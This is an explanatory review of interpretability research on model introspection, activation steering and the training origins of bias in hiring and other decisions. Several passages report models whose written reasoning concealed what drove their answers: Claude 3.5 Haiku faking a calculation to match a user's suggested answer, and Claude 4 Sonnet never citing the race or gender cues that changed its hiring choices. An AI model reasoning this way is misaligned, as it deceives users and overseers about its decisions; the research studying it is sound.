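*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage process by which Gemma 3 27B detects injected vectors. Internal features called evidence carriers respond to a vector soon after it enters the network. Different concepts activate different carriers, which then suppress a common set of "gate" features that otherwise make the model answer "no". A single direction that pushes the model towards "yes" can't explain this detection, because in 23.3% of the tested pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both for the difference between the two vectors and for its opposite.

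The ability to detect injections appeared in post-training. The base model claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. In Olmo 3.1 32B, training on pairs of better and worse answers helped, but supervised fine-tuning did not.

Post-training also suppresses the ability. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and earlier research had found a direction in the activations that drives refusals. Macar and colleagues suspected that refusal training also teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. When they removed the refusal direction from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%.

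| Model | Source | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Macar and colleagues | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | Macar and colleagues | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The rates for Qwen and Llama come from whichever layer gave the highest rate and exclude incoherent replies, so they aren't strictly comparable with Gemma's. Lederman and Mahowald also found signs of suppression. When their models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than with no injection, but later layers reversed the increase. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that its network contains no trace of what it denies.

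Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, used a task that a model can't solve just by becoming more likely to answer "yes". The prompt listed ten words, and the researchers either injected a concept at one of them or changed nothing. The model had to give the label of the word where the concept was injected, or answer "none". Averaged over six labelling schemes, Gemma 3 12B named the right position 66% of the time, Qwen3 4B 54% and Llama 3.1 8B 44%, compared with 10% for random guessing among the positions.

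Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. One group controls whether the model reports a change, and the other helps select the position. When the researchers redirected the second group's attention to a different word, the models most often named that word instead. The internal state therefore caused the reports, through a path the researchers could manipulate.

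This doesn't answer the objection that the models detect anomalies in general, and Zou and colleagues don't deny it. They argue that detecting an internally caused anomaly is a form of introspection if the report depends on the internal state and doesn't merely translate it into words. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes the dispute with Singh and colleagues mostly about terminology. The accuracy figures should also be discounted somewhat, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, and Llama wrongly reported a position in 37% of trials with no injection.

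A model may also need very little ability to locate a change. When Rubin and colleagues trained their classifier on Olmo 3 32B before any pretraining, while its weights were still random, the classifier found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the labels. Even an untrained network carries traces of where someone disturbed it, so a trained model may be able to report the location without being able to report on the rest of its computation.

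### Masked tests on ordinary questions

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. He gave them questions from standard benchmarks, altered part of their computation in some runs, and asked them whether anything had changed. In matched sham runs he altered nothing, so a model that always claimed to detect a change would score no better than chance.

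The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that an altered run gets a higher detection score than an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The models scored about 0.5007. With more than 11,000 pairs of runs, Ferrara could also rule out an effect larger than 0.15 percentage points, which is a much stronger result than failing to find one.

Yet the networks' activations did contain information about the alterations. In two of the models, a linear classifier applied to the activations distinguished altered from unaltered runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, and it made no errors at the last layer before the answer. One Qwen model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but stated lower confidence in it after an alteration. When Ferrara tested a model fine-tuned to report such changes, the model correctly classified all 100 altered and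 all 100 unaltered runs, although its training had not included those alterations.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Zou and colleagues, who used models of similar size. They selected the concepts, layers and strengths that worked best, which probably explains part of the difference. When they injected random vectors of the same size as a control, the models did worse than chance at naming the position, so success may depend heavily on what the researchers inject.

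Most later results are evidence against introspection. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) describes injecting a state associated with pain into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, a classifier could detect it at the point where the answer formed, and the model could be trained to name it without error. Without that training, the model's reports exceeded those in matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points. *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), by Derek Shiller of Eleos AI, reproduces a year of concept-insertion experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. The companies that own the most promising models don't let outsiders alter activations, so he thinks it is now up to researchers with that access to show that their models are different.

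### From an inserted concept to a rejected applicant

The sceptical argument's premise that a model cannot observe what drives its judgements is too strong if applied to every model and every internal state. Some models report injected concepts with almost no false alarms, researchers have found parts of the networks that produce these reports, and fine-tuning can make the reports nearly perfect for a narrow class of changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of language models, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

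The experiments support a narrower premise. Unless developers have trained a model to report a particular kind of internal state, we shouldn't assume that its account of an ordinary judgement comes from whatever drove that judgement. It may sometimes, but we can't tell when from the account alone.

Detecting an injected concept is very different from knowing why one rejected an applicant, so models' success at the first does little to weaken the narrower premise that a model cannot see the sources of its own bias. An injected "bread" vector has nothing to do with the conversation, and the mechanisms that researchers have found respond to such disturbances. A learned bias against employment gaps is part of how the model normally processes applications, so there is no reason to expect a mechanism that detects anomalies to respond to it. Even if it did, the models in these experiments were much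 worse at naming a concept than at reporting that one was present, and an employer would need to know what the bias was.

An explanation of a rejection is also a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Even if a model could read its own activations perfectly and report that something like "unreliable" was active while it processed the application, this wouldn't show that the gap had activated this state, or that the applicant would have succeeded without it. Such an inference can go wrong, as in Lindsey's "bread" experiment, where Claude claimed a word as its own because a related concept had been active beforehand.

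Developers could try to train models to report biases, as Ferrara's fine-tuned model learned to report alterations. The developers would need many examples in which they already knew what had influenced the decision, and would have to check that the skill carried over to biases nobody had planted. A classifier trained on the activations needs labelled examples too, but it doesn't depend on the model to describe the bias.

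## Looking for bias inside the network

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can record its activations while it processes a job application, without asking the model anything. But the recording contains thousands of unlabelled numbers for every token at every layer. Researchers mostly use four tools to interpret it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether the applicant is a woman. Rubin and colleagues used probes to detect altered activations, as did Ferrara.

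A direction, such as Lindsey's "bread" vector, is a line through the space of possible activations. If the activations for women's applications differ on average from those for men's, subtracting the men's average from the women's gives a gender direction. An application's position along it measures how strongly the network represents the applicant as female rather than male.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. Researchers label a feature after looking at the texts that activate it, so they don't have to choose the concept in advance as they would with a probe.

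An attribution graph connects such features into chains. For a single prompt, it estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the model's answer.

### Information that is present but not used

A probe may read an applicant's gender from the activations perfectly even if gender has no effect on the decision. The network has to represent gender to choose between "he" and "she", for example. To find out whether the decision depends on gender, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the decision changes.

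*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, which was typical of either Black or white Americans. The model treated the two groups alike in approval rates and confidence. But the average difference between its activations for the two groups grew from layer to layer, from zero to a length of about 1,200 near the end of the network.

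Tripathy and Buckmann then added multiples of this difference to the activations. In the middle layers, this reversed nearly all the decisions they tested, but mainly in one direction. Shifting the activations for white applicants towards the Black average turned approvals into denials, while the opposite shift for Black applicants had much less effect. In Qwen2.5 14B, the shift for Black applicants had the larger effect.

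They conclude that a model can pass a test of its outputs while keeping an internal bias that could affect decisions. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The smallest push they tried was five times the average difference between the two groups of names, so the experiment exaggerates the racial signal far beyond anything a name produces. They also made the model consistently biased by fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 numbers in a single layer, but a developer could probably train in almost any bias that way.

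*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. In a hiring task, several models showed no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups, although their internal representations of candidates' expertise differed by race and gender. Shifting the activations along the expertise direction changed which candidates the models hired.

Adding a signal shows that a decision can respond to it. If removing a signal that is already there shrinks a measured bias, that is better evidence that the decision depended on the signal. The removal test requires a model whose outputs are already biased.

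### Bringing out a bias in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found such models by making a standard hiring test more realistic. They took real IT résumés, changed the names and pronouns to signal the candidate's race (Black or white) and gender (male or female), and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

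In the simple version of the test, four open-weight models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added the name of a real company, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only "yes" or "no".

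Asking these commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this version because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Across the main experiments, interview rates differed by up to 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages in Meta's text that praise a variety of backgrounds, a possible cause of this pattern, left the gaps about the same size.

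Karvonen and Marks searched the models' chains of thought for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no response that mentioned race or gender as a reason. They also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, with its trained reasoning switched on, changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. It never cited a demographic factor in its reasoning for those decisions either.

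In one pair, the candidate had spent about 20 years in military IT. Claude accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that the core skills would transfer to a private company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that a military background might not put him in the top tier.

### Editing race and gender out of the activations

To remove these gaps, Karvonen and Marks needed directions for race and gender. They computed them from a separate set of short invented scenarios by Tamkin and colleagues, which Christian and Mazor later adapted for their own tests. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the texts about each group and subtracted one average from the other. They then divided each number by its standard deviation, so that numbers that vary a lot in general would not dominate, and rescaled the result to length 1 to get a direction **u**.

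They also calculated a neutral point *b* on that direction, halfway between the two groups' averages **r**₊ and **r**₋:

*b* = ½ ( **r**₊ · **u** + **r**₋ · **u** )

While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every activation **v** to the neutral point and leaves the rest of it alone:

**v′** = **v** − ( **v** · **u** − *b* ) **u**

The full edit subtracts one such term for race and another for gender, at every token and every layer.

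As an invented example, suppose activations have two numbers instead of thousands, and the average activation is (10, 5) for one group and (4, −3) for the other. The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so **u** is (0.6, 0.8) if we skip the division by standard deviations. The two averages lie at 10 and 0 along **u**, and the neutral point is 5.

Now the model reads one résumé under two names, which produce the activations (8, 4) and (5, 0).

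| | First name | Second name |
|---|---|---|
| Activation **v** | (8, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Position along **u** | 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 8 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3 |
| Distance from neutral point | 3 | −2 |
| Edited activation **v′** | (8, 4) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.2, 1.6) | (5, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.2, 1.6) |

After the edit, the two activations are identical, so later layers can't use them to treat the candidates differently. They match exactly only because I chose names that change the activation along **u** alone. If the names also changed it in another direction, the edit would leave that difference in place.

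In the real models, the edit always cut the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, and typically to under 1, including in scenarios with a different company and a strict selection rule. Although the directions came from simple invented texts, they evidently capture something that the models also use when they read real résumés.

The edit had side effects, though. The table gives each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of all candidates the model accepted in the realistic setting.

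| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of the bias. That can't fully explain the result for Gemma 3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points after the edit. Even if race and gender had each produced an 11-point gap, and the edit had raised everyone to the rate of the most favoured group, the average would have risen by only about 11 points. The edited directions probably also encode something else that affects the decision.

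### What the edit reveals about the source

This experiment mainly provides evidence about the internal state, one of the four meanings of "source". The gaps nearly vanished when Karvonen and Marks neutralised the race and gender directions, so most of the name's effect on the decision passed through information along those directions.

The edit also helps when a detail signals more than race, as fraternity membership did in the paired tests. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from some résumés and added an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or from Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured the résumés with Howard or Morehouse. When the researchers neutralised race and gender, using directions from texts unrelated to the colleges, that preference shrank greatly. The models had apparently inferred race from the college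 and then used it.

The experiment doesn't show how the network turned race into a preference. The edit is like removing the names from job applications, which stops a recruiter from favouring anyone because of their name but doesn't explain why the recruiter did so before. Because the edit applies to every layer at once, it also doesn't show the step at which race starts to affect the decision.

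The edit also doesn't show where the bias came from. Preferences learned in pretraining and from later rewards could both depend on the same race direction, and the edit would block either. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that alignment training shifts a model's internal representation of disability towards lower hiring odds, and its representations of race and gender towards higher odds. Finding this required comparing training stages as well as examining the activations.

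Removing a bias by editing activations along one direction also does not prove that the network has a single part devoted to race. Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace the racial difference in Gemma's activations to particular features of a sparse autoencoder, and *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that information about race and ethnicity is spread over many features in three other open models. Someone who looked only for a "race feature" could easily miss a bias that such an edit would remove.

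### Tracing one answer backwards

A direction captures one concept that researchers chose beforehand. With attribution graphs, a more ambitious method, researchers trace a particular answer back through whatever steps produced it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

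They first trained a replacement for part of the network, with 30 million features in place of its ordinary units. The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt they added correction terms that nobody can interpret. The graph shows how the features influence each other and the output. Because it describes the replacement rather than Claude, the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing features in the original model.

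In one example, Claude had to work out cos(23423), which it can't do directly, and then multiply the result by 5. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and gotten 4. Claude wrote out what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8, though the true value is about 0.755. The graph contained a path from the user's "4" and the "5" in the problem to a group of features for dividing by 5, and from there to 0.8. Claude had worked backwards from the user's answer to find the cosine that would produce it.

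Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the number the user suggested, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new number. For comparison, they used the square root of 0.64. The graph showed Claude calculating the square root of 64, and changing the user's suggestion did not change the answer.

This is a clear case of researchers finding the cause of a biased answer inside a network even though the model's written reasoning concealed it. Doing the same for an unknown bias would be much harder. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find something like this before they looked, and they say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The graph shows how the hint led to 0.8, but not why Claude deferred to the user, because the method takes as given the attention patterns that determine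 which earlier words the network draws on.

A counterfactual test would have revealed the user's influence too, since changing the suggested number changed the answer. The graph also showed the division by 5, which nobody could have confidently inferred from the outputs.

### Does reasoning remove the bias or hide it?

A model that reasons before it answers often gives fewer stereotyped answers, as Apsel and Jones found for some models. Looking inside the network might show whether the reasoning removes the underlying association or only keeps it out of the answer. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tried to find this out for gender bias in five open models with 7 to 32 billion weights.

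Each question offered a stereotyped answer, an answer that reversed the stereotype, and an option such as "cannot be determined", which was always correct. Adding the prompt "Let's think step by step" had mixed effects. On one benchmark, Llama 3 8B's share of correct answers rose from 43% to 76% and Mistral 7B's from 64% to 95%. On another, the share for QwQ, a model trained to reason, fell from 85% to 68%. On a third, QwQ chose the correct option equally often with and without the prompt, but the prompt raised its score for preferring stereotypes over their opposites from 0.35 to 0.70.

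Pearman and colleagues then studied the attention heads of three Qwen models. When a model gave a stereotyped answer, certain clusters of heads attended more to the stereotyped option. When it chose "cannot be determined", their attention was roughly balanced. Reasoning made attention more balanced overall, but not consistently in these clusters. The researchers did not switch the heads off, so their results don't show whether the imbalance caused the answers or only accompanied them.

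Pearman and colleagues also trained probes to predict, from a model's activations during reasoning, which kind of answer it would choose. Most of the probes were very accurate, even at layers where attention was balanced. The researchers take this as evidence that the bias is still encoded throughout the network and that reasoning has only a shallow effect.

I don't think the probes support that conclusion, because they predict the model's answer, not its attitude to gender. Once a model has written that the question can't be settled, a probe should be able to predict from its activations that it will choose "cannot be determined", whether or not any bias remains. A better test would remove a gender direction with and without reasoning, as Karvonen and Marks did for hiring, and compare how much the answers change.

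Pearman and colleagues labelled 257 of the reasoning texts by hand, trained classifiers on the labels and applied them to another 27,308. Openly biased statements appeared in response to only one of the four benchmarks, which they say was the only one released after the models' training data ended. They suspect that the models had learned how to behave on the older benchmarks. But because there was only one newer benchmark, its subject matter, which includes people's economic status, could also explain the difference.

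### A test of whether reading activations helps

In each of these studies, the researchers knew roughly what they were looking for. An investigator who notices an odd decision usually doesn't, and would like a tool that can identify the cause from the model's activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether current tools can do this and found that they provided no benefit beyond reading the conversation.

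Their system is called CHIVE, for "Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits". It starts with prompts mostly from real chatbot conversations and samples 30 responses to each from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour. An agent built on the same model then typically runs 10 to 15 experiments to investigate. In each, it edits the prompt, collects another 30 responses and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour changed. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

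In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although it returns 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names had caused it.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a quiz. Each item is a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of a particular behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the cases in between. The false claims are plausible because they come from ideas that the investigating agent had chosen to test. They also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed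 several things at once, or results that didn't repeat, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the other conditions it could also make up to five requests to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations:

- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the most active features at chosen tokens, with their labels
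- a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of the activation at each chosen token
- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations

The scores are AUROC values, as in Ferrara's experiment, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
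| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3 8B. Changing the number of requests or tokens didn't help, and neither did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to find better prompts and settings for each tool.

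The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its yes-or-no verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards "this edit won't matter". Its accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on the edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

An accurate description can mislead the predictor. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers on Twitch set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which is reasonable because xQc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned slightly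 towards the right answer.

The tools' outputs described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but the predictor could mostly get the same information from the conversation.

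### How far the negative result reaches

These tools had helped investigators in earlier contests, where researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden quirk. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a quirk leaves traces in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt, and that an investigator can spot them as out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, so nothing looks odd. A learned bias against employment gaps would be hard to spot for the same reason. The gap is in the application, so an investigator would already expect a tool to show that the model represents it.

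Defenders of the tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses, not test them. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are few, but they suggest that thinking of the right explanation is often easier than confirming it.

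The quiz has limits as a test of these tools. Anyone who can run the model can get the answers by making the edits, but developers mostly use activation-reading tools for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested. Most of the behaviours were also simple, like coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, and more sophisticated ones may have clearer internal representations. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows the highest achievable score. Despite these limits, the team concludes in a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that causal claims from such tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence".

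CHIVE also didn't let the predictor change anything inside the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment itself. Its result is therefore not evidence against edits like the one for hiring. Karvonen and Marks worked on both studies, and the results are compatible, since changing activations can show what caused a decision even though reading them rarely does.

Karvonen and colleagues used the same data to train two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models became about as good at this as Opus 4.8 was from reading the conversation. But when the team trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's behaviour as well as their own, neither predicted itself better than the other model did. The training had taught them facts about a model's behaviour, but neither showed any sign of privileged access to itself.

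### When several mechanisms fit

Even if an investigator finds a mechanism that accounts for a bias and passes every test, other mechanisms might do the same. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards for such explanations identify only one explanation, and studied networks small enough to check every candidate.

The paper's main example is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either. These methods give the same outputs by different steps, so it seems reasonable to ask which one a network uses.

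The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in it, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logical steps consistent with their activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total, and most were incompatible with each other.

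A stricter test did not single out one explanation either. The researchers started instead from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where changing the activations had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether. So an explanation can correctly predict the result of every intervention on its own steps and still not be the only one that does.

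The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but didn't solve the problem of multiple interpretations. These are toy networks, and a large language model learns far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at that scale, but argue that anyone who thinks so should show why.

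For a model that marks down employment gaps, one research team could therefore describe the responsible state as "unreliable" and another as "less experienced", and both descriptions might pass the available tests. This is a serious difficulty for anyone trying to determine what the model really represents.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation can be good enough if it lets people predict and control the behaviour, whether or not it is unique. The hiring edit, for example, closes most of the gap between Black and white candidates, and an employer can confirm this by counting decisions, without knowing what else the edited direction might represent. But explanations whose predictions match on every application tested so far can still differ on the next one, so an employer who starts to use the model for a different kind of job would have to measure the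 gap again.

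## Which stage of training a bias comes from

To find which stage of training a bias comes from, researchers compare models with different training histories. Editing a model's activations can remove a bias without showing when the model learned it.

One way to find which stage of training a bias comes from is to give the same test to a base model and to the post-trained version built from it. If only the post-trained version shows the bias, the bias became visible during post-training.

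The other way, called cross-tuning, needs at least two base models and two instruction datasets. Researchers fine-tune each base model on each dataset, then check whether the biases of the resulting models depend more on the base model or on the dataset.

### An early test of inherited bias

Before chatbots became common, researchers were already asking which stage of training a bias comes from. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the "bias transfer hypothesis", the idea that a model picks up stereotypes in pretraining and carries them into whatever task it later learns. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an earlier, much smaller language model, to guess people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. The model recognised surgeons about 1.3 times as often when the original biography had used "he" rather than "she".

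Steed and colleagues then altered the pretrained model by weakening its link between pronouns and occupations, adding random noise, and replacing it with a network that had no pretraining. The gaps hardly changed. Across the 28 occupations, the gaps with and without pretraining had a correlation of 0.93. The share of women's biographies for each occupation in the fine-tuning data explained most of the pattern.

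Pretraining and fine-tuning evidently interacted, so that result does not settle the matter in favour of fine-tuning. Balancing the numbers of men's and women's biographies in the fine-tuning data did almost nothing to reduce the pretrained model's bias. Across the study's two tasks, rebalancing the fine-tuning data helped only when the model had no pretraining.

### Swapping the instruction data

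Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, introduced cross-tuning to study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice like those psychologists find in people. They used two base models, Olmo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction dataset normally used with each. Olmo's is Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant, and T5's is Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers trained each base model on each dataset three times with different random seeds, for 12 models in total.

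The researchers measured 32 biases by comparing the model's answers to a neutral prompt and to one that should trigger the bias. To test for anchoring, for example, they used a neutral prompt that asked what share of some testing equipment the model would allocate to a new procedure. In the second prompt, they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A positive score means that the model's answer shifted in the same direction as people's answers typically do.

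The 32 scores form a list called the model's bias vector, and models with similar biases have vectors that lie close together. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models by base model and then by instruction dataset, and asked which grouping fitted better. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which for a single model is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is its average distance to the other models in its own group and *b* is its average distance to those in the other group. The average over all models is near 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 if they overlap.

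Grouping by base model gave 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for grouping at random. Only the base model result was statistically significant. When the researchers replaced the 32 averages with about 6,000 scores for individual scenarios, grouping by base model still gave a higher value than grouping by instruction data (0.066 compared with 0.034), and both results were significant.

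The base model mattered more than the instruction data, but its score of 0.104 is low. Two models with the same pretraining were on average only about 11% closer together than two with different pretraining. For instruction data, the difference was about 4%.

Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 and Mistral, using Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. This check is useful because those groups had fine-tuned all the weights. In their main experiment, Itzhak and colleagues had trained only adapters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to save computing power, so that experiment may understate the effect of instruction data. T5 and Olmo also have different architectures, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between the two base models, not just the text they were trained on.

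One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The results show what the base model contributed. Scores for the fine-tuned models are averages over three seeds.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After Tulu-2 | After Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Neither base model showed much bias. Both became biased after fine-tuning, but in opposite directions, and the choice of dataset made little difference. Itzhak and colleagues attribute such results to a latent bias that a model acquires in pretraining and that fine-tuning reveals. The table is consistent with this, but it is also consistent with the two base models having no such bias and learning different things from the same examples.

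### How much depends on the random seed

The random seed can change a model's bias scores, although it should have nothing to do with bias. It determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. In the three runs of Olmo on Tulu-2, the score for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, was −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27. Across all 32 biases, scores varied slightly more between seeds than the models' accuracy on MMLU did.

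Averaging scores over random seeds helps separate a dataset's effect from chance. The averages for Olmo trained on Tulu-2 had a correlation of 0.49 with the scores of the publicly released model trained on that data, and the correlation for T5 trained on Flan was 0.59. Both correlations are moderate, and an investigator with a single run could easily blame a dataset for a bias that arose by chance.

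The random seed used in pretraining also affects bias. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten small open research models from the Pythia family that differed only in their seed. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching sentence that reversed the stereotype. Overall scores on one benchmark were within 3.94 percentage points of each other, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.44 points. Similar overall scores can therefore hide large differences between seeds in particular biases, although scores for a single category are based on fewer sentences and so would vary more anyway.

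### Comparing models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about a different kind of bias. They tested for favouritism towards particular countries in seven base models from American, French and Chinese developers, and in the chat model each developer had built from its base model.

Each test described a conflict between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent tested all 28 pairs of eight countries, swapped the countries' roles and order, and ran every test in English, French and Chinese. Their main results come from the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the model usually chose a different country for each question,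 as it should if it prefers one of them.

Preferences are reported in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and positive numbers favour China. In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, not significantly different from neutral, and the chat version scored +2.91.

Raising *e* to the power of a log-odds score gives the odds. For the chat model, *e*^2.91 is about 18, so the odds were 18 to 1 in China's favour. Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift, but that is the shift from perfect neutrality. The base model started slightly below neutral, at odds of about 0.86 to 1. The score rose by 2.91 − (−0.15) = 3.06 between the two models, so post-training multiplied the odds by *e*^3.06, or about 21.

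The other Chinese models changed much less:

| Model | Base | Chat version | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | 21 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | 3.9 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | 1.5 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.8 |

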